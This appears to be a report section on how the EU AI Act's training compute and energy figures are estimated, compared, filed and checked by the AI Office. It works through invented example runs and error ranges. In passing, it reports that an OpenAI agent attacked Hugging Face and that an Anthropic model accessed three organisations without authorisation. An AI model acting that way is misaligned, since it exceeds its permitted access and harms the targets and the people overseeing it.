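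No developer seems to have published a frontier model's total compute in 2025 or 2026 after outsiders had estimated it. The evidence suggests that estimates are off by a factor of two or three when the analyst has some real information about the training run. When the developer has revealed almost nothing about a model, nobody has been able to check the estimates.

### Why estimates are getting harder

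A leaked parameter count is much less useful when the model is sparse. DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many parameters in total as it uses for any one token, so for a similar model, an estimate of training compute based only on a leaked total could be more than ten times too high.

GPU-hours are a poor guide to operations in reinforcement learning, because GPUs reach a much lower utilisation when generating text. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% for this stage in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, which shows how little outsiders know about it. If a developer spends 100 million H100-hours on pre-training at 40% utilisation and another 100 million on reinforcement learning at 5% to 20%, the total is 1.6 to 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. An outsider who applied 40% to both stages would get 2.8 × 10^26.

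This matters more now that post-training is no longer tiny. According to Epoch AI, most language models once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. But by one estimate, the compute used for the new reasoning techniques is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that used 1% as much compute as pre-training would match it in eight months. Epoch AI did not expect such growth to last much more than a year, but outsiders can't tell what level it reached at each company before it stopped.

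Private synthetic data is even harder for outsiders to see. A developer may use a large unreleased model to generate training text for a smaller public one, and outsiders cannot tell from the public model how much text the developer generated and discarded. Epoch AI's article on GPT-5 leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

Compute is also harder to estimate when a developer uses several types of chip. When OpenAI's chief executive promised "well over 1 million GPUs" by the end of 2025, Epoch AI thought the number plausibly covered several generations. An H100's peak speed is more than three times an A100's, so an estimate based only on the number of GPUs could be wrong by that factor, in addition to any error in the assumed utilisation.

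### When an order of magnitude is enough

Rough estimates work well for long-term trends. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of notable models has grown four to five times a year since 2010. The original Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, took 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP, and Grok 4 took almost 70 million times as much. Even with a tenfold error in either number, the ratio would still be in the millions. Random errors also tend to cancel out over 428 models, though an error shared by the estimates for recent frontier models would not.

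Rough estimates can also show that a model is far above a legal threshold. For Epoch AI's whole range to lie above 10^25 FLOP, a "Confident" estimate has to be at least 3 × 10^25, a "Likely" one 10^26 and a "Speculative" one about 3 × 10^26. The estimate for Grok 4 meets even the "Speculative" minimum. The estimate for Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba released in September 2025, is 1.5 × 10^25, below all three minimums. In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models that it believed were above the threshold and another 22 that it thought were below but could not rule out.

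An estimate accurate only to an order of magnitude is too imprecise to rank Grok 3 against GPT-4.5, or to tell whether a developer used less compute this year than last. It is also too imprecise for planning electricity supply. The worked estimate for GPT-4.5 corresponds to an average load of 43 to 143 megawatts, so a utility deciding on a grid connection would have to ask the data centre's operator for a more precise figure.

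## Comparing filed, published and estimated figures

A company may file a compute figure for a model and publish a GPU-hour count in its model card, while a research group estimates the same training run from news about the company's data centre. These figures can differ by a factor of three even when all the arithmetic is correct, because each may count different work.

### Checks before a comparison

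Anyone who wants to set two figures side by side can go through these checks in order:

1. Convert both figures to the same unit. GPU-hours need no conversion if both runs used the same type of chip.
2. List the training stages in each figure. Some developers count only pre-training.
3. Find out whether either figure includes generating private synthetic data, and whether it includes the discarded part.
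4. Find out whether either figure includes failed runs and experiments. GPU-hours from a cloud invoice usually do.
5. For energy, find out whether the figure covers the GPUs, the whole servers or the whole building.
6. Round the more precise figure to match the other one.
7. Estimate the error in each figure. If the gap between the figures is smaller than the combined error, treat them as equal.

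If one figure includes a training stage that the other leaves out, a reader can sometimes subtract that stage. DeepSeek made this possible for V3 by listing the GPU-hours for each stage. Without such a breakdown, the narrower figure is still a minimum for the broader one. For example, a developer that publishes 2 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training alone has shown that its cumulative total is above 10^25 FLOP.

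The first check is what each figure measures. Arcep (2025), the French telecoms regulator, told the European Commission that 84% of 754 AI models come with no environmental information, 14% with indirect information and 2% with direct information. In the study it cited, by Luccioni and colleagues, 84% and 2% are shares of the tokens that OpenRouter's customers used in May 2025. Arcep seems to have reported shares of use as shares of models.

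### One training run, four figures

An invented example shows how much the figures can differ. Model X is a dense language model with 100 billion parameters, trained on H100s. An older model with 400 billion parameters generated 2.5 trillion tokens of private synthetic text for it, and the developer kept a fifth of them. During reinforcement learning, Model X generated 1 trillion tokens of answers and trained on all of them.

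| Work | Utilisation | FLOP | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 13 trillion tokens | 40% | 7.8 × 10^24 | 5.5 million |
| Reinforcement learning, updating the model | 30% | 0.6 × 10^24 | 0.56 million |
| Reinforcement learning, generating answers | 10% | 0.2 × 10^24 | 0.56 million |
| Generating private synthetic data | 20% | 2.0 × 10^24 | 2.8 million |
| Failed runs and experiments | 30% | 4.3 × 10^24 | 4.0 million |

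For energy, assume that each GPU and its share of the server draw 1,050 watts throughout, and that the PUE is 1.2. The same project then produces these figures:

| Figure | What it covers | GPU-hours | Training compute (FLOP) | Training energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed, narrow definition | Parameter updates | 6.6 million | 8.4 × 10^24 | 8.3 GWh |
| Filed, cumulative definition | The above, generated answers and private synthetic data | 9.4 million | 1.1 × 10^25 | 12 GWh |
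| Published GPU-hours | Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 6.6 million | 9.4 × 10^24, if the reader assumes 40% utilisation | 4.6 GWh, if the reader multiplies by the chip's rated 700 watts |
| Outside estimate | A cluster of 8,000 H100s for 90 days | 17 million | 2.5 × 10^25, at an assumed 40% utilisation | 22 GWh |

The GPU-hours and energy in the first row include generating answers, because a job log would rarely separate that from the weight updates. The compute figure excludes it, though the Commission's annex is unclear on whether it should count. Including it would raise the figure from 8.4 × 10^24 to 8.6 × 10^24.

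The provider must file the cumulative total for this run, rather than the narrow figure, because the total exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the developer had made its synthetic dataset public, the 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP used to generate it would not count toward the total. The cumulative total would then be 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, and the provider would file the narrow figure, even though the model and the operations performed to make it would be the same.

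The published count gives a result quite close to the narrow filed figure, but partly by luck. The count excludes synthetic data, which the cumulative figure includes. A reader who assumed 50% utilisation instead of 40% would get 1.2 × 10^25 and might think it confirmed the cumulative figure, but the match would come from an error in the utilisation assumption making up for the missing stage.

In this example, the training stages used 6.6 million of the 17 million GPU-hours, and synthetic data, experiments and idle time took up the rest. The outside analyst knew the size of the cluster and the length of the project, and reasonably assumed that the whole cluster was training Model X. The resulting estimate is 2.3 times the cumulative total, a typical error among past outside estimates. A range of a factor of three either way would include the true total.

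### How the errors combine

Converting compute into energy adds the uncertainty in utilisation, power and PUE to any error already in the compute figure. The table gives each range as a factor above or below its central value.

| Source of error | Range | Factor either way | Share of the combined uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The Commission's 30% margin | 1.30 | 40% |
| Utilisation | 30% to 50% | 1.29 | 38% |
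| Power per H100, with its share of the server | 970 to 1,100 watts | 1.06 | 2% |
| PUE | 1.1 to 1.6 | 1.21 | 20% |

If all four errors pushed in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a factor of 2.2. That is unlikely if the errors are independent, because some will offset others. For independent errors that multiply, the combined factor f follows from the separate factors:

(ln f)² = (ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)² + (ln f₄)²

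This gives a combined factor of 1.5, which slightly understates the uncertainty on the low side, since 30% below a number is a factor of 1.4 rather than 1.3. Widening the utilisation range to the full 20% to 60% raises the combined factor to 1.9.

For Model X, the filed 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the middle of each range give an estimate of 11 GWh, with a range of 7.2 to 17 GWh. The actual figure of 12 GWh falls within that range.

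The error in a filed compute figure can be related to the error in the utilisation used to convert it to GPU-hours. If the provider calculated compute from GPU-hours and an assumed utilisation of 50%, converting back with the same 50% recovers the GPU-hours exactly, even if the assumption was wrong. Using 40% instead would overstate the GPU-hours by 25%, even if 40% were the true utilisation. The conversion is therefore more accurate with the utilisation given in the provider's description of its method, even if that value looks wrong.

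Knowing the GPU-hours directly is better still, because it removes the two largest sources of error. The remaining sources, power and PUE, together introduce an error of about a factor of 1.2.

Energy figures can also be used to estimate training compute. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the Commission considers when it designates a model as having systemic risk. According to Better Regulation's copy of the annex, *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, the Commission may use the amount of computation in FLOP or infer it from a combination of variables such as estimated cost, training time and energy. Energy alone would be a weak basis for this estimate. Even if a model is known to have used exactly 12 GWh on H100s, which corresponds to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, uncertainty about utilisation, power and PUE gives a range of 8.7 × 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^25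 FLOP. Uncertainty about the type of chip would widen the range further.

### What rounding removes

National authorities receive compute only as an order of magnitude. Epoch AI's figures for eight large models show how much that loses:

| Model | Two significant figures | Power of ten only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
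| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 10^26 |

The eight different figures are reduced to two values, one ten times the other. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 have the same value, although the estimate for Grok 4 is more than three times as high. Llama 3.1 405B and Claude Opus 4 appear to differ by a factor of ten, but their original figures differ by a factor of 3.9.

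The last column drops the digits before the power of ten. The Form doesn't prescribe a method, so a provider could instead round to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B would then move up to 10^26, and both Grok models to 10^27. If providers used different methods, the entries could put two models in the wrong order.

Rounding down to a power of ten can also exaggerate small differences. Model X's narrow and cumulative totals differ by about a quarter, but they become 10^24 and 10^25, a tenfold difference.

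Rounding to the nearest factor of ten removes useful precision from filed figures, because a provider that meets the 30% margin knows its compute much more precisely than that. The digits lost from the outside estimates in the table were never very reliable.

### How two honest providers can disagree

Suppose two companies each train a copy of Model X, and both make their synthetic data public. The first multiplies parameters and tokens and gets 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The second takes its 6.6 million GPU-hours, assumes 50% utilisation as in the Commission's example, and gets 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

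Both results are acceptable because the first company's total is just within 30% of the second's. But the first company would conclude that its model is below the systemic-risk threshold, while the second would have to notify the Commission that its model is above it. Better records of the second company's utilisation would settle the matter, but the company can stay within the margin without collecting them.

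Energy entries can diverge further, since the Commission has set neither a margin nor a boundary for them. One company could read the sensors in its GPUs, multiply by the PUE and file 5.0 GWh. Another could meter its servers and file 8.3 GWh. A third could include synthetic data and failed runs and file 17 GWh. If each described its method properly, none would have misled anyone, and the AI Office could see why the numbers differ, though it might not be able to convert one into another.

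### The delegated act that could set one method

Article 53(5) of the Act allows the Commission to adopt a delegated act to "detail measurement and calculation methodologies" for the Annex XI documentation, in particular for its two points on compute and energy (quoted from a copy of the provision, myctrl.tools' *Article 53.5*). The Commission does not appear to have done so.

By November 2024, AI Office staff had explained the order of work at an online event, which Kroet (2024) reported in *EU Commission aims to regulate environmental impact of AI through delegated act*. Laura Jugel, a legal officer, said the office would start by asking providers to track the energy used in training and had asked standards groups to look for a comparable method. Kilian Gross, a head of unit, added, "Once we have the methodology, we can put this in a delegated act." Two years later, the Commission was still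 working on the methodology.

The annex to the Guidelines could become the binding method for calculating training compute if the Commission filled a few gaps. The Commission would have to decide how to count attention, whether the narrow definition includes compute used to generate answers in reinforcement learning, and what utilisation a provider may assume when it has no measurement.

The Commission would be starting almost from scratch on energy. An act would have to state which stages and failed runs to include, where to measure, and which months the PUE should cover. Measuring at the servers, as Ebert and colleagues recommend, would make entries comparable before cooling energy is added, but the Commission would probably have to permit estimates where servers have no meters.

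Unless providers had to recalculate their older figures, a common method would leave figures filed before the act not directly comparable with those filed after it. The act also would not bind developers when they write voluntary model cards, though a company that had calculated a figure by the official method would have little reason to publish a different one.

### The Commission's study and the possible label

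The Commission has ordered a study on how to measure and encourage energy-efficient, low-emission AI, and in April 2026 it opened a targeted consultation to support it. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) gives the consultation's closing date as 15 May. Spencer Jones's *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight* (2026) gives 10 May. According to *EU targets AI energy consumption transparency*, a page by the testing and certification company Nemko, 10 May was the deadline for expressions of interest.

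The consultation covered training and inference. According to Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU*, the Commission invited component and service suppliers as well as developers.

Spencer Jones lists the data that the Commission considers necessary for a full picture:

- operations and the number format used, power draw, energy use and load factors
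- electricity consumption, measured by software or by physical meters
- chip models and configurations, location and data centre overheads
- measurement methods, assumptions and information on the energy supply

A reader with all of this could carry out most of the checks above. The Form collects some of it in separate fields, including operations, energy and hardware days by chip type. It has no separate compute or energy field for number format, load factor or PUE, so those appear only if the provider mentions them in its description of the method. Even the longer list omits failed runs, which can change an energy total more than any item on it.

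The study may also lead to a label for energy and emissions. The consultation asked for suitable indicators of AI performance, which suggests that the Commission is thinking of measuring energy relative to what a model does. Such a measure would suit inference better than training. A large training run can look wasteful but add very little energy per answer if a billion people use the model. Including emissions would make models even harder to compare, because emissions also depend on the grid and on purchases of clean power.

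Digital Watch reports that the AI Office has promised a summary of the responses based on aggregated data. Neither the summary nor the study appears to be out yet.

### Standards

Article 40 of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to ask European standards bodies for documents on reporting and documentation processes to improve the resource performance of AI systems, and on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models.

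It is unclear whether the Commission has made that request. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that its standardisation request of 2023, amended in 2025, covers the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43, none of which is the documentation duty for general-purpose models. Arcep notes that in October 2025 the Commission said a separate request on energy reporting was still to come. But the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, describes a request covering general-purpose models on an undated page as if the Commission had already issued it. It may be describing the later request or the one that Article 40 calls for. Either way, it confirms that the standards bodies have not delivered the standards and that detailed documentation requirements therefore do not exist.

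The closest thing to a European standard is a draft from Joint Technical Committee 21, the AI committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a listing by the German standards institute DIN, identifies the draft as prEN 18287 and dates its German and English version to November 2026. The draft sets requirements for evaluating the environmental impact of AI systems and services from first plans to disposal.

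Outsiders have trouble following this committee's work. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained that a few large companies dominate it, and the Commission had told the group that it held no documents showing which organisations the experts belong to. The Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration (European Commission, 2026). The Ombudswoman nevertheless asked for more openness, according to an announcement two days later (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The committee's membership matters because, if it also writes the energy method, its choice of boundary could favour some developers over others.

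Other standards bodies are also working on AI's environmental impact. CEN-CENELEC's *Environmentally sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025) are technical reports, which give information but set no requirements. ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, reached a final draft of its *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026) in April 2026. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has a draft recommendation, L.1472, on emissions and energy consumption. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* presents the draft as part of the agency's work towards a stable measurement method. The engineering association IEEE has a working group, P7100, on AI's environmental impact. A member of that group contributed to Sustainable AI Coalition's *Towards a coordinated global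 approach to AI environmental sustainability standardization* (2026), along with people from the ITU, CEN-CENELEC and several companies. The need for a paper to coordinate the standards suggests that developers may have several methods to choose from instead of a common one.

Most of these documents also cover more than Annex XI does. Life-cycle assessments include emissions, water and materials, whereas a provider has to file only the model's electricity use. The Green Software Foundation promotes a specification for measuring the carbon intensity of AI software as emissions per unit of use. A developer could follow one of these methods and still not know whether to include a failed run in the megawatt-hours it files. Judging by their scopes, none of them is meant to standardise how FLOP are counted either.

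The most concrete progress has been on data centres. In September 2026 the Commission approved a scheme to rate them on energy and water efficiency, subject to two months of scrutiny by Parliament and the Council (Telecompaper, *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme*). The energy classes depend on power usage effectiveness (PUE), calculated by a set method. The Commission is also consulting on minimum performance standards until 14 December (ManagEnergy, *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*, 2026).

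A reliable PUE could cut the combined error from about 22% to 6% in an estimate based on known GPU-hours. In an estimate that starts from FLOP, it would only reduce the error from a factor of 1.52 to 1.45, because the errors in compute and utilisation remain. A European rating would not help with a model trained in the United States.

### Which comparisons hold now

Without a common method, a comparison is reliable only if the gap between the figures is larger than their errors could explain. The next table shows how many times larger one compute figure must be than another for a reader to be fairly sure that the run with the larger figure used more compute. It assumes that both figures cover the same stages.

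| Compute figures compared | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Two filed figures | 1.9 times |
| Two GPU-hour counts for the same chip, utilisation unknown | 2.2 times |
| A filed figure and a "Confident" Epoch AI estimate | 3.1 times |
| Two "Confident" estimates | 4.7 times |
| Two "Likely" estimates | 26 times |
| Two "Speculative" estimates | About 120 times |

The first row is the worst case under the 30% margin. The other rows combine the errors as above, assuming that each range is a 90% range and that the errors are independent. Two estimates by the same analyst may need a smaller gap, because a shared mistake, such as assuming too high a utilisation for both, cancels in their ratio.

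The third row shows that a more accurate filed figure hardly improves a comparison with a rough estimate. Eliminating the 30% error in the filed figure would lower the required gap only from 3.1 to 3.0.

By these standards, readers can safely conclude that Llama 3.1 405B took more compute to train than DeepSeek-V3, because the totals differ by a factor of roughly ten and both developers published most of the inputs. They can also conclude that Llama 3.1 405B took more energy than BLOOM. The plausible totals for Llama are 33 to 41 GWh, while BLOOM's final run took 0.433 GWh, and no choice of PUE or server overhead could account for a difference that large.

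The leading closed models can't be reliably ranked by training compute. Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of 1.7, which would be too small a gap to rank them even if both figures had been filed. Developers' own energy figures can't be reliably ranked either when it is unclear what they cover. Including experiments and synthetic data raised the total for the Olmo 3 family from 1.9 to 12.3 GWh. Filed energy figures have the same problem, and only a regulator that has both providers' descriptions of their methods can tell whether the figures cover the same activities.

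## What regulators can check and learn from non-public figures

The AI Office can use compute and energy figures to decide whether a model carries systemic risk, check what a provider has told it, follow industry trends and inform energy policy. The AI Act sets out a procedure only for the decision on systemic risk, and that procedure uses compute figures rather than energy figures.

### From a compute figure to a classification

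Under Article 51, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which puts the burden of proof on the provider rather than the AI Office.

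Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. In its Guidelines, the Commission expects providers to estimate cumulative compute before the main training run starts, since they have to reserve processors in advance. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking cumulative compute for as long as the model exists. A notification gives the compute to two significant figures and describes how the provider estimated it. The Commission receives this figure without having to request it, unlike the Annex XI documentation, but the notification doesn't include an energy figure.

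Erben and colleagues suggest that a provider knows it will cross the threshold when it commits its computing resources, which they estimate happens between a few days and four weeks before training. Training a frontier model typically takes two to six months, so a provider that notifies on time should give the Commission at least about six weeks' warning before the model is finished. They also propose that the notification include the number and type of processors, the expected utilisation, the number format and the planned duration. The AI Office could use those details to redo the calculation, whereas with only a total and a description of the method, it can do little more than judge whether the method makes sense.

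The Commission's reading that the duty to notify can arise during training seems the better one, because Article 52 expressly covers models that *will* meet the threshold, and those words would have very little effect if the duty began only at release. A provider might object by citing Article 2(8), in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. That exclusion matters more for a model that a developer trains and never places on the EU market, because the AI Office may never receive any figures for it.

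A provider can argue in its notification that the model does not present systemic risks despite its training compute, for example by submitting benchmark results. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, but it will not accept safety measures as a reason for exemption. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. Since "high-impact" means comparable to the most advanced models of the day, a provider with a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP should find this easier to argue as frontier training runs grow.

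The systemic-risk obligations apply from the moment a model crosses the threshold, even if the provider fails to notify the Commission. In that case, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider.

Article 52(6), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, sixteen months after the notification duty began, the Commission does not appear to have published one. The list would not give compute totals, but it would settle many disputed cases, such as the 22 models that Epoch AI thought were below 10^25 FLOP but could not rule out as exceeding it. Without the list, outsiders cannot tell whether a model was too small to qualify, its provider won an exemption or its provider never notified the Commission.

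### How the AI Office has used its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to compel providers to act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that build on each other. Article 91 lets the Office demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if those are insufficient or if its scientific panel raises an alert about a systemic risk. Article 93 lets it require changes or a recall. Christoph gives a lower maximum fine for refusing information, 1% of turnover, but Article 101 does not set a separate maximum for this.

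The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, whose company represents model providers in the EU, infers from the requests that the Office expects providers to have checked their models against the criteria for systemic risk and drafted their documentation.

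The requests that officials have discussed in public concern safety incidents. In mid-October the Commission's head of digital policy, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the requests followed an OpenAI agent's attack on the AI platform Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the Office found insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Office had asked both for more information, including the number of incidents and what the companies had changed since.

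The subjects officials have named do not include compute or energy. The August requests may have covered them, because both are part of the documentation the Office expects providers to have ready. But no public evidence shows that the Office has tested a compute or energy figure since it gained the power to demand one.

The Commission does not seem to have used Article 92 either. In September, a Commission spokesman quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) said it could evaluate models and "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them. Two months later, three civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers were still urging the Commission, in an open letter, to move on from information requests to evaluations.

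An evaluation would help only partly with checking compute. The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allow access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. This access can extend to every level that the provider's own staff have, and beyond. With the weights, the Office could count the parameters itself, but it could not work out the number of training tokens or GPU-hours. The machines that host a model may not be the ones that trained it, so the Office would probably have to request the training run's job logs under Article 91.

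### A consistency check on an invented filing

The AI Office can do a good deal with the Form alone, because several of its fields describe the same training run. Suppose that a provider files these entries for a dense language model that saw each training token once:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 200 billion |
| Training data | 20 trillion tokens |
| Training time | 50 days, and 500,000 H100 days |
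| Training compute | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Training energy | 2,000 MWh |

The architecture formula confirms the compute:

6 × 2.0 × 10^11 × 2.0 × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware entry is 12 million GPU-hours. At the H100's 16-bit peak speed, that many hours would yield 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the run achieved 56% utilisation:

2.4 × 10^25 / (12 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 0.56

This utilisation is near the top of the usual range but not suspicious. Providers report hardware days on the Form to only one significant figure, so the true number could be from 450,000 to just under 600,000, depending on how the provider rounded. That rounding alone means utilisation could be anywhere from 47% to 62%. Some use of 8-bit numbers would also explain a high value.

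The filed energy figure of 2,000 MWh, however, looks too low. It works out at 167 watts per GPU. At their rated 700 watts, the GPUs alone would use 8,400 MWh. With the rest of the servers and the cooling, the range used earlier for H100s gives about 12,800 to 21,100 MWh. Even if the 1,250 eight-GPU servers were idle for all 50 days, they would use almost 2,800 MWh at the idle power that Latif and colleagues measured.

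The provider may have an innocent explanation. The entry could cover a single training stage, or someone may have put tonnes of carbon dioxide in the megawatt-hour field. On a grid that emits 0.24 kg per kilowatt-hour, using 8,400 MWh emits about 2,000 tonnes. The AI Office would start with the provider's description of its method and, if that didn't explain the figure, request the calculation and the job log. It has no reason to doubt the compute figure, which agrees with the parameters, the tokens and the hardware days.

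An energy figure that is too high can matter more. Suppose another provider files 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the systemic-risk threshold, with 200,000 H100 days and 14,000 MWh. The compute and hardware entries are consistent, implying 53% utilisation. But the energy comes to 2,900 watts per GPU, far more than an H100 and its share of the server and cooling could draw. That much electricity would normally power 8 to 13 million GPU-hours, not the declared 4.8 million. At the same utilisation, those hours would yield 1.5 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

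The AI Office would want to know what the provider used the extra electricity for. If it was failed experiments, the model may still be below the compute threshold, because their compute doesn't count and there is no rule on whether providers should include the energy those experiments used. If it was generating private synthetic data, the provider should have counted that compute, and the model is probably above the threshold. Energy has no legal threshold, but in this case the energy figure could reveal a mistake in the compute figure.

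When the Office applies the formula, it has to count only active parameters and include repeated passes over the same data. Even then, agreement between the figures may not show that they are accurate. A provider that calculated its energy use by multiplying GPU-hours by the chip's rated power will always pass a test that divides energy by GPU-hours.

### Verifying declared and undeclared runs

Erben and colleagues recommend comparisons of this kind, including an independent estimate of hardware hours from the reported energy. If two compute estimates differed by more than a factor of ten, they would treat the gap as implausible and therefore as evidence of non-compliance. They note that honest estimates by different methods can differ by a factor of two.

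A tenfold limit is generous. In the first invented filing, 2,000 MWh would power about 1.1 to 1.9 million GPU-hours, 6 to 11 times fewer than the provider declared, so the filing might pass even though that much energy could not have kept the servers idling. A tenfold tolerance would also let a provider declare just under 10^25 FLOP for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 and go unchallenged. The AI Office would do better to ask questions once a gap exceeds a factor of two, and to keep the factor of ten for deciding whether a provider is likely to have broken the rules.

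No comparison within a filing will catch a provider that invents a consistent set of numbers. Nor will it find a model that the provider never declared. For those cases the study considers evidence from elsewhere:

| Source of evidence | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | The size and length of a customer's training run | The AI Office has no clear right to them |
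| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Who has access to enough processors | About 75% of data centres are outside Europe |
| A map of large computing clusters | Which companies could have trained a large model | Capacity does not reveal how a company used it |
| Benchmark scores | Models that do too well for their declared compute | Better training methods have the same effect |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate under-reporting | Someone has to come forward |
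| Activity logs built into chips | Almost any large run | The technology doesn't exist yet |

Cloud records would be the most direct evidence. Cloud companies already collect data on their customers' workloads for billing, and a customer that uses tens of thousands of linked processors for weeks is probably training a large model. But these records give an upper limit rather than a total, and a developer could split its work among several cloud companies. Some of the largest developers, such as Google, also own their clouds, so the AI Office would be checking their filings against their own records. Erben and colleagues suggest that providers could voluntarily request data from their cloud companies and submit them as proof. This would mainly help honest providers support their figures and would do less to expose dishonest providers.

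The map of clusters is more useful for finding undeclared training runs at the frontier than near the legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP or more needs a very large site, which is hard to hide. At 50% utilisation, 2,000 H100s can reach 10^25 FLOP in about 117 days, and a company with that many H100s does not stand out. Undeclared models just above the threshold are therefore the hardest to find, though they also matter least of those it covers.

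Whistleblowing is the only item in the table that the AI Office has clearly put in place. When enforcement began, it launched a secure tool for people who work with AI providers to report possible violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An engineer who saw a training run exceed 10^25 FLOP would know more about it than any outside check could establish.

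The Digital Omnibus also gave the AI Office inspection powers (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). These powers cover AI systems that a company builds on its own model and systems inside very large online platforms, but not models as such. It is unclear whether the Office could use an inspection of a chatbot to examine the underlying model's training records.

The November open letter argues that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and it asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims, including those about compute use. Uuk lists Pour Demain among the groups behind the letter. Christoph cites an earlier Pour Demain report, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A consistency check takes an analyst about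 an hour, but following up a bad result with a company's lawyers takes much longer, so staffing is likely to limit verification more than the calculations do.

### Trends that only filings would show

With a large set of filings, the AI Office could calculate figures that outside researchers have to guess. Dividing compute by hardware days gives the utilisation, and dividing energy by hardware days gives the power per processor. Epoch AI has a utilisation rate for only 63 models, so filings from a few dozen providers could soon make the AI Office better informed than anyone else. These calculations are useful only where providers measured their figures. If most providers assumed 50% utilisation, as in the Commission's example, the average across all filings will be close to 50% whatever the actual utilisation was.

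Better data would help the Commission most in setting the threshold itself, which it can change by delegated act. One option Erben and colleagues discuss is to keep the threshold one order of magnitude below the largest known training run. With Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but that estimate could be off by a large factor. Filed figures would give the Commission a firmer starting point and reduce the risk, also raised by Erben and colleagues, that companies time their disclosures to push the threshold up or down.

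The study favors continuous review by a permanent expert body over a fixed formula, and recommends that regulators publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall, so that developers can plan. People outside the regulator would find it hard to assess a threshold based on secret figures. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 and said that filings showed the old one captured too many ordinary models, developers and researchers would have to take that on trust.

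The filings are less useful for energy policy. The European Commission's *In focus* (2025) called the lack of actual consumption data a fundamental challenge in regulating data centres. It relied on an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres in the EU used 70 TWh in 2024 and would use 115 TWh by 2030. The first invented model, at 12,800 to 21,100 MWh, would account for at most 0.03% of the 2024 figure, and even Epoch AI's figure of 310 GWh for Grok 4 would be less than 0.5%.

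Many of the largest training runs take place outside Europe, and the Form's compute and energy fields do not record where. A grid planner needs to know how much power a site will draw next year, but a filing gives the total energy used to train a finished model. Most of an AI service's future energy demand will probably come from answering requests, for which the Form collects no energy figure. Filed energy figures could still show whether training is becoming more efficient and help the Commission design the measurement method it is working on.

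### What the figures leave out

The AI Office sees the documentation only when it asks for it, so its data on any trend will have gaps unless it asks every provider regularly. It may never learn the total training compute of a model below the threshold, and the providers of these models have the strongest reason to keep the count low.

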